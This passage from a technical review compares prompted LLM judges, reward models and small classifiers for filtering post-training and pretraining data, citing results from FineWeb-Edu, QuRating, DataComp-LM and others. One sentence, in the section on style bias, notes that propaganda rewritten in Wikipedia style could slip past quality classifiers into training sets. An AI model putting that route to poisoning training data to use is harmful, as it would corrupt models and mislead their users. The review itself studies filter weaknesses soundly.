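The prompted judges used prompts from two existing benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The table shows how often each selector agreed with the human vote on all pairs, on pairs with similar responses, and on pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. The last column comes from a separate test with answer keys, in which the selector chose between a correct and an incorrect response by the same model.

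| Selector | All votes | Similar responses | Shorter answer preferred | Correct answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Arena-Hard prompt | 67.3% | 67.1% | 52.3% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, AlpacaEval prompt | 65.3% | 64.9% | 45.3% | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Arena-Hard prompt | 64.3% | 64.0% | 45.3% | 63% |
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 55.8% | 69% |
| Nemotron-4-340B (reward model) | 59.3% | 57.7% | 62.7% | 61% |
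| Baseline that favours the longer answer | 59.8% | 61.3% | 6.1% | 46% |

With the AlpacaEval prompt, Llama-3.1-70B beat 12 of the 13 reward models tested, both on all votes and on those comparing similar responses. The 12 included Nvidia's Nemotron reward model, which is almost five times as large and had clearly beaten the leading prompted models on the hard pairs in RewardBench. A high RewardBench score evidently did not guarantee agreement with ordinary users.

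The exception was Athene-RM-70B, which beat Llama with either prompt. Some of the researchers behind the benchmark had also worked on Athene. With the Arena-Hard prompt, Llama fell behind two more reward models on similar responses. A good reward model could therefore match a prompted judge of about the same size, though a developer would have had to know which reward model to pick.

Length explains part of Nemotron's poor result. People preferred the longer answer in roughly 60% of the votes, so a baseline that always picked the longer answer did slightly better than Nemotron. When people preferred the shorter answer, Nemotron was the most accurate selector, and Llama did worse than chance. Llama's lead therefore comes partly from favoring longer answers, as the voters did, and a developer may not want to pass that bias on to a student model. On the test with answer keys, where length is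 no advantage in itself, Llama was two points ahead of Nemotron with one prompt and two points behind with the other.

Frick and colleagues also used nine of the reward models to train language models. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the response that a reward model ranked highest with one it ranked lower. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each reward model's pairs and collected 12,190 votes on the copies through Chatbot Arena.

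The student trained with Athene-RM-70B scored 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model. Four of the nine students, including the one trained with Nemotron, which scored 1172, were slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. Among these top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse students. The experiment shows that picking a reward model by its benchmark score is risky. It doesn't show that a prompted judge would have done better, because it didn't train a student with one.

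### How ActiveUltraFeedback chose its judge

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tried both types of selector in a training pipeline while building a dataset of preferred and rejected responses. Thirty open models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, answered about 60,000 prompts. The pipeline chose two responses to each prompt, and a judge decided which was better. An 8-billion-parameter student then learned from the pairs through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the student to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones.

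The judge was Qwen3 235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters. It rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, with a separate prompt and rubric for each. The prompts told it to write only a digit. Instead of using that digit, the researchers looked up the probability the model gave to each of the five possible digits, scaled the probabilities to add up to 1, and took the average rating they implied:

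score = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅

Suppose the judge gives one response a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. It would most likely write "5" for both, but their scores, which are probability-weighted averages, are 4.6 and 4.9. The final score is the mean over the four qualities.

Melikidze and colleagues compared this method with three others on 60,829 pairs that already had a preferred response.

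| What the judge wrote | How the researchers got the score | Preferred response scored higher | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | Average over probabilities | 76.7% | 0.0% |
| Digit only | The digit it wrote | 75.4% | 14.7% |
| Reasoning, then digit | Average over probabilities | 73.5% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning, then digit | The digit it wrote | 73.4% | 12.1% |

Reasoning before scoring made the judge's probabilities too concentrated. For 88% of the pairs, the judge gave practically all the probability to a single digit on every quality for both responses, so the averages carried no more information than the digits themselves.

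The table does not quite establish the researchers' conclusion that reasoning degrades the judge's performance, because they counted ties as failures. If they had broken ties at random, the third method would have reached about 79% and the second about 83%, both above the 76.7% of the method they chose. The lower figures may therefore reflect coarser scores rather than worse judgement. The chosen method did score higher on RewardBench 2, with 74.4% compared with 69.8% for taking the most probable digit.

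The much smaller Skywork reward model led the same benchmark with about 84%. But when Melikidze and colleagues used its rewards to label the data in early experiments, they saw "significant degradation" in the students, so they kept Qwen3.

This is the most direct evidence that a prompted judge can be safer, since the reward model had passed the standard test and still produced worse student models. But the evidence is limited, because the researchers published no figures for these early experiments, didn't describe the set-up and didn't suggest a cause. The problem might have come from the reward model's judgements, or from something easier to fix, such as how the pipeline used the scores.

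The final pipeline still used a trained evaluator, a reward model, to narrow down the responses that Qwen3 judged. Having Qwen3 rate all 30 responses to every prompt would take a lot of compute, so the reward model first predicted their quality and estimated how uncertain each prediction was. The pipeline used these estimates to choose two responses for Qwen3 to compare, then trained the reward model on Qwen3's verdicts.

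The researchers tested several ways of choosing the two responses. For each, the table shows the average gap between the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected responses, and the student's gain over its starting average of 50.6% on four benchmarks.

| How the pipeline chose the pair | Responses judged per prompt | Gap in judge's scores | Student's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 0.96 | 4.6 |
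| Best of four, with one of the other three | 4 | 0.94 | 3.6 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 |
| Two that the reward model predicted to be strong (DTS) | 2 | 0.27 | 2.3 |
| One predicted to be strong and one weak (DRTS) | 2 | 2.78 | 12.7 |
| Always Qwen3 32B against Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 1.63 | 13.7 |

The students learned most from pairs with a clear difference in quality and little from pairs of two strong responses, even though the preferred responses in those pairs were excellent. For this type of training, the developer needs a selector that can recognise bad responses as well as good ones.

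The last row weakens the case for prompted judges. The pipeline assumed that the larger Qwen model had written the better response, and the student improved more than with any method that used the judge. Most of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that also uses a model as the judge. The simple method did less well with two other training algorithms and produced much worse data for training reward models. Still, a developer using DPO on ordinary chat data might not have needed a judge.

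### New domains, changeable criteria and reasoning

A main argument for prompted judges is that they can handle unfamiliar material. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) tested this in Korean in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*. They wrote 90 questions about Korean knowledge and culture, collected answers from 31 models, and had people rate the answers. When asked to choose between a good answer and a poor one, GPT-4o was right 87.8% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 89.1%. A model's skill at judging English answers predicted how well it judged Korean ones better than its score on a Korean knowledge test did.

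However, reward models handled the change of language as well as prompted judges did. Both often failed to penalise answers in which people had deliberately inserted false facts or mistakes about Korean culture. The general ability to tell a good answer from a bad one seems to carry over to a new domain, but a judge still needs specialist knowledge to notice specialist errors. A general model may lack the knowledge needed to filter medical or legal text.

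A clearer advantage of a prompted model is that its criteria are easy to change. The *AlpaGasus* prompt had a blank for the quality to be rated, so the researchers could replace "accuracy" with "helpfulness" and run the filter again. To change a reward model's criteria, its developer would have to collect new preferences. Fine-tuned judges accept new instructions but may not follow them. When Huang and colleagues prompted Auto-J to look specifically for factual errors in answers to questions, its accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 59.6% with its usual prompt. GPT-4 scored 72.5%. On one safety test, however, the adapted prompt raised Auto-J's accuracy from 71.8% to 86.9%.

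The same flexibility makes the wording of a prompt important. In tests by Frick and colleagues, Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer to maths problems 86% of the time with the Arena-Hard prompt and 63% with the AlpacaEval prompt. That gap is larger than most gaps between models. A developer who doesn't test the prompt on labelled examples could easily use the worse one, so a prompted judge also needs some labels, though far fewer than a trained evaluator.

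The evidence on whether models judge better when they reason before giving a verdict is mixed. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning first raised GPT-3.5's score on PandaLM's test from 64.4% to 70.0% and GPT-4's from 75.8% to 77.1%. JudgeLM and PandaLM could not benefit because they kept to their usual output format and wrote no reasoning, even when asked. Reasoning probably helps most with subjects like maths, and least when the judge has to rank several good answers by small differences.

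The best general models of late 2026 are stronger than all the judges in these experiments and should be harder to fool with polished writing. But GPT-6 scored only about as well on a sample of RewardBench 2 as Qwen3 did on the full benchmark.

### What a large judge costs

For small datasets, cost is rarely a reason to avoid a prompted judge. In *AlpaGasus*, filtering reduced the computing cost of training the 13-billion-parameter student from about $225 to $41, excluding the cost of ChatGPT's ratings. A developer who trains several students on the same filtered data would save again on each one.

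Reasoning makes judging much slower. Melikidze and colleagues report that Qwen3 judged about 12,000 pairs an hour when it wrote only digits and about 800 when it reasoned first. At those speeds, their 60,829 pairs would take about 5 hours without reasoning and 76 hours with it.

A developer can also reserve the large model for difficult cases. Huang and colleagues used JudgeLM to evaluate every example and sent the half on which it was least confident to GPT-4. Across four tests, average accuracy rose from 69.7% with JudgeLM alone to 77.5%, close to the 78.9% from using GPT-4 throughout. Even an evaluator with serious weaknesses can be useful if its output helps identify when it is likely to be wrong.

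Prompting a large model is less practical for pretraining data because there is much more text to rate. Melikidze and colleagues used about 600 hours of GPU time to rate all 30 responses to every prompt, or a little over one second per response for the four ratings. At that rate, rating the 322 million rows of web text in *Edu-QuRating* would take more than 100,000 GPU hours. Asking one question instead of four would cut this to about a quarter, which is still a lot of computing for filtering.

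## The case for labelling with a large model and filtering with a small classifier

Developers usually have a large model rate only a sample of a web corpus, then train a small classifier on those ratings to score the whole corpus, because prompting the large model on every page takes so much computing. The classifier thus applies a standard of quality set by the large model's ratings to billions of pages. Supporters argue that this keeps most of the large model's judgement while using a small fraction of the computing.

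*LittleLearner* (2026) describes a training set limited to what American children learn by the end of fifth grade. Its developers estimated that it would cost about $46 million to have Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, label all of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used web dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens. That is about $35 per million tokens of web text, so the estimate probably depends heavily on how much the model reads and writes besides the page. The developers instead labelled a subset and trained classifiers on those labels.

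### How FineWeb-Edu selects educational pages

FineWeb-Edu is the best-known product of this method. Its researchers drew it from FineWeb, their collection of 15 trillion tokens of English web text, which they had already cleaned by applying simple rules and removing near-duplicates. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains how they chose the educational part.

They began by having Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, rate 460,000 randomly chosen pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt has the model add up the score one point at a time. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) quotes most of the criteria. A page gets its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if advertisements surround it. It gets a second if it covers such material superficially or in a disorganised way,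 and a third if it is fit for educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula. The fifth point is for pages perfectly suited to teaching in primary or grade school. The researchers tried several prompts, and this additive scale worked best. They specified school-level knowledge to stop the model from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of scientific papers.

Next, the researchers trained the classifier. An embedding model with 110 million parameters turned each page into a list of numbers representing its content, and a linear regression learned to predict Llama's rating from those numbers. They trained only the regression and left the embedding model unchanged. They used 410,000 of the ratings for training and kept 50,000 for testing.

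Finally, they ran the classifier over all of FineWeb, rounded its scores to whole numbers and kept every page that scored at least 3. On the test pages, this cut-off gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 82%. If precision and recall were equal, Llama would have rejected about 18 of every 100 pages the classifier kept. The F1 score measures agreement with Llama, so it doesn't measure Llama's mistakes.

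A cut-off of 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. A cut-off of 2 leaves 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The researchers chose 3 because it best balanced results on tests of knowledge and reasoning, where strict filtering helped, against results on other tests such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday description.

*The FineWeb Datasets* measured the benefit by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each dataset it compared. Filtering FineWeb to make FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, another open web dataset, needed about 300 billion to do as well.

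These tests suit the filter, since MMLU and ARC consist of exam questions and the prompt asks for material useful in schools. The gains elsewhere were less clear. FineWeb-Edu has proportionally more text about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel. A model trained on it was better at predicting Wikipedia articles, academic papers and computer code, but worse at predicting ordinary web pages and forum posts. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Ultra-FineWeb* that after 380 billion tokens, a model trained on the unfiltered FineWeb does better than one trained on FineWeb-Edu on HellaSwag and two other tests of everyday reasoning.

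The method also depends on the model that supplies the labels. For a German version, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to label 500,000 pages. It had considered two models with 27 and 32 billion parameters, chosen for their wide language support, but found them weaker on average. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) compared possible labelling models and prompts on 100 texts before labelling a larger set. Half were Romanian pages annotated by hand for the study, and half were translations from FineWeb-Edu. A sample this small can identify a poor labeller, but it can't show which of two good ones is better.

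### Labels from pairwise comparisons

A rating from 0 to 5 is a coarse label, and a model may not apply the scale consistently. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) therefore had GPT-3.5 compare pages in pairs. They had ranked ten documents by writing style themselves, then tested how well GPT-3.5 could reproduce the ranking. Its Kendall correlation with their ranking was 0.61 when it rated each document from 1 to 10, and 0.79 when it compared all 45 possible pairs. Leaving ties aside, it put about 36 of the 45 pairs in the researchers' order by rating and about 40 by comparing. The pairwise results also varied less between runs. The test covered only ten documents, one quality and one judge, but the finding fits the wider evidence that models compare texts more reliably than they score them.

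For the full dataset, GPT-3.5 compared 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four questions: which text has the better writing style, contains more facts and trivia, has more educational value, and requires more expertise to understand. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and sampled several answers to estimate the confidence of each judgment. They then trained the QuRater, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to score each text on each question.

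The training used the Bradley–Terry formula, with one difference from an ordinary reward model. The label for a pair was the judge's confidence, which could be any number from 0 to 1. If the judge chose B over A 80% of the time, training pushes the gap between their scores towards

s_B − s_A = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

When the judge was evenly split on a pair, training pushed the two scores towards each other, so the QuRater learned that the texts were similar in quality. Most pairs joined random pages from across the corpus, which puts all the scores on one scale. Training a reward model on responses to the same prompt does not do this. On pairs outside its training data, the QuRater agreed with GPT-3.5 more than 93% of the time.

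Wettig and colleagues scored a corpus of 260 billion tokens and trained student models with 1.3 billion parameters on selections of 30 billion tokens. For some selections, they kept only the highest-scoring documents. For others, they drew documents at random with a probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the score and τ controls how strongly the scores count. They scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1 and set τ to 2, so a document scoring two standard deviations above another was e (about 2.7) times as likely to be drawn. The table shows the students' average scores on ten tasks.

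| Quality | Highest-scoring documents only | Random draw weighted by score |
|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 |
| Required expertise | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 |

A student trained on documents chosen without regard to score averaged 44.9, and one trained on 50% more of them averaged 46.8. Selecting for educational value helped about as much as that extra training. For that quality, the weighted draw and keeping only the top-scoring documents tied on average, but the weighted draw improved the student on all ten tasks, while keeping only the top documents made it worse at some of them. The weighted draw had a better average for the other three qualities. Keeping only top-scoring documents seems to leave out too many kinds of text.

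The choice of question mattered as much as the selection method. GPT-3.5 could recognise good writing, yet selecting training data for it hardly helped. The model also sometimes misinterpreted the question about educational value and gave high marks to pages that were about schools and universities but taught nothing. The researchers did not train a student model on data selected with ratings of individual pages, so it is unclear how much the pairwise labels contributed to the gains. *Edu-QuRating* keeps the pairwise method but replaces the general questions with narrower educational ones.

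### A prompted judge and a classifier on the same pool

FineWeb-Edu and QuRating compared small classifiers with random selection and some simpler filters, but not with a prompted model that reads every page. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang et al., 2024) made that comparison. Researchers often test filters on different corpora and with different training settings, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement. DataComp-LM fixes the pool of web pages, the student model and the training procedure, so only the choice of data varies.

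The prompted judge was AskLLM, the yes/no method that Sachdeva and colleagues used to score web pages. Li and colleagues tried several models and prompts on a small scale and got the best results from Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It processed up to 1,024 tokens of each page. The main alternative was fastText, a very simple classifier based on the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a page.

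Each student had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 28.8 billion tokens. The table shows its average score on 22 core tasks and on the full set of 53. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

| Filter | How it selects pages | Core tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | Words typical of chosen good examples | 30.2 | 15.4 |
| Top-k average logits | A small model finds the wording plausible | 29.2 | 14.7 |
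| Perplexity | A small model finds the text predictable | 29.0 | 15.0 |
| AskLLM | A prompted model says "yes" | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| No added filter | – | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| Classifier on embeddings | Resemblance to chosen good examples | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| Semantic deduplication | Removes pages with similar content | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| PageRank | Keeps pages from much-linked sites | 26.1 | 12.9 |

AskLLM gained 1.1 points on the core tasks, while fastText gained 2.7. Over all 53 tasks, the model trained on data selected by AskLLM did slightly worse than one trained with no added filter. Two methods that used a model with only 154 million parameters also did better than AskLLM. Li and colleagues decided that a larger trial of AskLLM was pointless because it needed so much compute.

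The researchers could not repeat the runs often enough to measure chance variation, so small differences in the table may mean little. Mistral-7B is also a weak judge by the standards of 2026. A much better model might select much better pages, but it would still have to process every candidate page.

The classifier on embeddings was also trained, yet it did worse than no filter, so the table does not show that trained evaluators generally beat prompted ones. The choice of training examples set fastText apart. Li and colleagues trained it to distinguish 200,000 "good" texts from 200,000 random web pages. Half the good texts came from OpenHermes 2.5, a machine-generated collection of instructions and answers, and half from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers took forum questions with at least three replies and paired each with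 its most popular answer, if that answer had a score of at least 5.

To find out how much these examples mattered, they trained fastText on other sets of good texts and used each version to select data for a student with 7 billion parameters. The student scored 41.0 on the core tasks when the good examples were the instructions and explanations. It scored 35.7 with Wikipedia articles, 34.7 with web pages from a collection called OpenWebText2, and 37.5 with a mixture of Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books. A student trained without fastText filtering scored 38.3, so three of the four sets gave worse results than leaving the filter out. The best and worst sets differed by 6.3 points, about four times the gap between fastText and AskLLM in the smaller experiment.

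The comparison therefore partly tested two descriptions of good text, AskLLM's prompt and fastText's training examples, which people had chosen and language models had partly written. Prompting a large model to rate sample pages, as for FineWeb-Edu, is one way to get such examples, but DataComp-LM shows that a good classifier can be trained without rated pages. In a separate test, 7-billion-parameter models trained on about 280 billion tokens scored 50.8% on MMLU with the DataComp-LM selection and 37.3% with FineWeb-Edu. The two datasets also differ in text extraction and deduplication, so the filters may account for only part of that gap.

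Li and colleagues also compared the filters' scores with human judgments. Sixteen graduate students and professors in AI marked 499 pages as good or bad training material, with three people judging each page. The instructions gave a recipe for noodles with mushrooms as an example of a good page and an advertisement for a radio show about 1980s rock as an example of a bad one. The researchers measured agreement by ROC-AUC, the probability that a filter scores a page people accepted higher than one they rejected, which is 50% for random guessing.

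AskLLM scored about 82% for agreement with human judgments of pages, compared with 73% for fastText, but it selected worse training data. The best and worst versions of fastText agreed with people about equally well. The human labels were noisy, with an average agreement between annotators of only 71%, but noise alone would not explain why the filter closer to human opinion produced the weaker model. Li and colleagues suggest that people may choose too narrow a range of texts.

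### What filtering a web corpus costs

The small classifiers differ greatly in cost among themselves. The table compares the published figures, including the estimate for Gemini Flash.

| Selector | Text scored | Reported cost | Cost per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 15 trillion tokens | 1,000 hours on 80 CPUs | 5.3 CPU hours |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 H100 GPU hours | 0.4 GPU hours |
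| QuRater | 260 billion tokens | 520 H100 GPU hours | 2 GPU hours |
| Gemini Flash (estimate) | 1.3 trillion tokens | $46 million | $35,000 |

The FineWeb-Edu classifier would need 6,000 GPU hours to score all 15 trillion tokens, which would cost $18,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per hour. The QuRater would need about 30,000 hours, or $90,000. The fastText figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who used fastText for *Ultra-FineWeb* because it needs no GPU. They call the FineWeb-Edu type of filter an "LLM-based classifier", but the 6,000 hours are for running the small model, which was trained on a large model's labels.

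Finding good training examples for the classifier can take more compute than running it. Testing each set of examples by training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 GPU hours. Wang and colleagues reduced this to about 110 by starting with a model that had almost finished training. They trained it on a final 10 billion tokens, 30% of them from the data under test, and measured how much it improved. When they checked this method on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, the results followed similar trends to those from training new models on each dataset.

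Using this lower-compute test, they assembled good examples from several sources, including pages that a language model had rated above 4, instruction data like that used in DataComp-LM, and textbooks. They also tried retraining the classifier on its own selections, which helped only the first time. Keeping only the pages that several classifiers had selected consistently improved the students.

### Whether the classifiers measure quality

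A filter can improve a student's test scores without measuring quality in general. The Apple study *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) examined classifiers that, like fastText, learn to tell a small set of good texts from ordinary web pages. Developers commonly assume that these classifiers find web pages similar to the good texts. If so, a student trained on the selected pages should become better at predicting the good texts.

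The researchers trained students with 350 million parameters, making the filter progressively stricter. As they did, scores on ARC's easier questions generally rose, but the students predicted most sets of good texts better at first and then worse. With the strictest filters, some students predicted the good texts worse than a student trained on unfiltered pages.

The explanation lies in what the classifier calculates. For a page x, an ideal classifier gives the score

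s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is the probability of finding such a page among the good texts and p_web(x) is the probability of finding it on the web. Suppose that worked solutions make up 2% of the good texts and 0.1% of the web, while news summaries make up 10% of the good texts and 5% of the web. A worked solution scores 0.95 and a news summary 0.67, even though news summaries are five times as common among the good texts. The classifier rewards a page for being unlike the rest of the web as well as for being like the good examples.

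Nait Saada and colleagues argue that this is an advantage, because the parts of a good collection that most resemble ordinary web pages tend to be its worst. To test this, they used a first classifier to select 20% of their web corpus and treated the result as a new set of good texts, large enough to train on directly. A student trained on this set scored 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier with the set as its good examples, and a student trained on the top 1% of the corpus, as ranked by that classifier, scored 53.8%.

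From results like these, they conclude that a filter is mainly useful for removing bad data at scale, and that developers should not use it to select a tiny "golden" subset. Their evidence supports the first claim better than the second, because students usually kept improving as the filter became stricter, and the winning selection in the last experiment was a very small part of the web. The "good" texts it beat were also filtered web pages, so the experiment does not show that filtered web text can outperform a large collection of carefully edited text.

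Their other criticism is more damaging. They argue that if a score measures quality, training on higher-scoring text should sometimes produce a model that predicts even the lower-scoring text better, because clean data are easier to learn from. They saw this when they made bad data by shuffling the words of some documents, but not when they ranked real pages by classifier score. They conclude that the score mostly captures similarity in style or subject, and that filtering works because it brings the training data closer to the benchmarks. A developer whose users do not ask exam-style questions may therefore gain less than the published benchmark scores suggest.

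In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how style affects classifier scores. They had a large model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Average scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average scores rose in all 26 subject areas examined.

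Most rewritten pages still scored below the cut-off of 3, but between 5% and just over 7% of pages, depending on the classifier, went from failing to passing. This is a large share for a filter that keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's text. Someone who wanted to get propaganda into a training set could rewrite it in the same way, and nobody checks pretraining data by hand on this scale.

Some of the increase may be legitimate. The FineWeb-Edu prompt treats disorganised presentation as a weakness, so a tidier version of the same page deserves a somewhat higher score under its criteria. A capable model can also make an explanation clearer by rewriting it, without adding facts. The experiment shows that presentation affects the score, but not that every reversal was a mistake.

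The fault may also lie with the labels rather than the classifier. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three people rate each of 100 pages with the FineWeb-Edu criteria, and their ratings averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. On a six-level scale with a cut-off in the middle, that gap is enough to change many decisions about which pages to keep. The researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. Even so, a small classifier that perfectly reproduced such a labeller's scores would also rate pages higher than people do.

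### Other languages and clusters of pages

Many languages have too few good texts to train a classifier on. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) investigated whether examples in one language could help filter text in another. Their classifier used embeddings from a multilingual model, which represents words with the same meaning in similar ways across languages. They trained students with 1 billion parameters on 103 billion tokens and tested them in the language of the data.

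In Spanish, students averaged 36.4% without filtering, 37.5% with a classifier trained only on Spanish and 38.6% with one trained on many languages. Chinese showed the same pattern, with smaller gains. In French, students averaged 39.5% without filtering, 40.9% with a classifier trained on French and 41.5% with one trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. The classifier that had seen no French examples apparently worked about as well as the one trained on French, since the 0.6-point gap between them is smaller than the 0.8 points by which changing a classifier's random seed could shift the French result.

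Turki and colleagues can't say whether their classifier recognised informative writing or just the formatting that Wikipedia articles and instruction data share in every language. If it was just the formatting, the method would have the weakness that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found in English. The strictness of the filter also affected the results. In French, keeping 15% of the data instead of 10% raised the multilingual classifier's result from 40.6% to 42.1%, which is more than the difference between the French and Nordic classifiers.

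*TBDFILTERING*, a 2026 Google study by Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, filters pages without a trained classifier. It groups pages with similar embeddings into clusters, arranged in a tree with large clusters at the top and small ones at the bottom. Gemini 2.5 Flash rates up to 100 passages from a cluster. The method accepts the whole cluster if the average rating is high enough and rejects it if the average is low enough. Otherwise, the model rates samples from the smaller clusters one level down. The large model therefore rates more passages from the parts of the web where good and bad pages are mixed.

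The researchers tested the method on three web datasets, with students of 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Filtering improved average scores by 1% to 5% relative to no filtering. With the same prompt, the cluster method did better than the FineWeb-Edu classifier for the two smaller students and about the same for the largest. The classifier's gains came almost entirely from ARC, while the cluster method improved the average across all eight benchmarks.

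Busa-Fekete and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because Gemini supplied the ratings for one method and Llama 3 for the other. The number of ratings probably also differed greatly. Their method had Gemini rate fewer than 10% of the passages, but FineWeb contains nearly 6 billion documents, so even 5% would mean about 300 million ratings, compared with 460,000 for the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

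## Combining prompted judges with reward models, and training the judge itself

A set of generated responses is usually much smaller than a web crawl, so developers can often score every response with two selectors. Some therefore use both a prompted judge and a reward model. They can combine the two scores, or use the large judge only where the reward model is unreliable. Developers can also train a language model to judge, which produces a selector with some features of a prompted judge and some of a reward model.

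### Llama 3's combined filter

Meta filtered the post-training data for Llama 3 with both a reward model and a prompted Llama 3 model. Examples whose reward model scores were in the top quarter counted as high quality. The prompted model rated general English examples on a three-point scale (accuracy, instruction following and tone) and code examples on a two-point scale (spotting bugs and serving the user's intention), and only the top rating counted as high quality. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the two models often disagreed, and that combining them gave the best recall on an internal test set. Meta kept an example if either model rated it as high quality.

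That result is less informative than it sounds, because a filter that keeps whatever either selector approves can't have lower recall than either one alone. Such a filter also keeps the bad examples that either selector approves, and Meta published no figures on these errors or on how often the selectors disagreed.

Meta had reason to worry about discarding too much. In a separate filter for responses containing code, a prompted judge could give one point for correctness and one for style, and Meta kept only responses that earned both. Benchmark results fell at first, mainly because the filter removed a disproportionate number of difficult prompts. Meta then revised the responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

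The top-quarter rule compares rewards across prompts, which reward models are not ordinarily trained to do. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, found that such comparisons still carry useful information. When they subtracted each prompt's average score, leaving only the differences within prompts, the selected responses were less helpful with all six reward models and both commercial judges they tested. Selection improved when they trained a reward model to match the average rating of each prompt's responses.

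Other developers require every selector to agree. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) used up to three prompted models to check generated examples for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Requiring approval from all three judges instead of one reduced the number of examples kept from 16,147 to 6,438, but accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.1%.

### When a second selector helps

Suppose a developer has 500 good responses and 500 bad ones, and two selectors that each classify 80% of both groups correctly. The value of the second selector depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

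| Rule | Errors of the two selectors | Good responses kept | Bad responses kept | Share of kept responses that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One selector | – | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Both must approve | Independent | 320 | 20 | 94% |
| Both must approve | Half shared (correlation 0.5) | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| Both must approve | Identical | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Either may approve | Independent | 480 | 180 | 73% |
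| Either may approve | Half shared (correlation 0.5) | 440 | 140 | 76% |
| Either may approve | Identical | 400 | 100 | 80% |

If each selector passes a bad response with probability 0.2 and their errors are independent, the response passes both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If their errors are identical, the second selector changes nothing under either rule. Averaging scores also partly cancels independent errors but leaves shared ones in place.

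A standard formula expresses this as an effective number of independent selectors. For n selectors whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten prompted judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. By this formula, the ten count as about 3.5 independent judges. (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower figure for its panel, as the title suggests.)

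Stronger judges were more accurate but shared more of their errors. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, although the models come from different companies. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. Two judges count as 1.3 independent judges at a correlation of 0.56, and as 1.9 at 0.07.

However, independence doesn't make up for poor accuracy. A majority vote of the three leading models got 93.3% of test pairs right, while a more varied panel of eleven judges got 91.5%.

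Hossain and colleagues did not test reward models, so these figures don't show how much a reward model's errors overlap with a prompted judge's. The disagreement between Meta's two selectors suggests that the overlap was limited. In the example above, selectors with independent errors would disagree on 32% of the responses, compared with none if their errors were identical. But Meta's selectors may also have disagreed because one was stricter. The reward model always approved a quarter of the data, whereas the prompted model could give its top rating to any share.

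### Weighting many weak selectors

Giving selectors equal votes can make the result worse when they differ in accuracy. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) tested a majority vote over four ways of using small models as judges. The vote averaged 20.4% on part of RewardBench 2, while the best of the four methods scored 34.5% alone.

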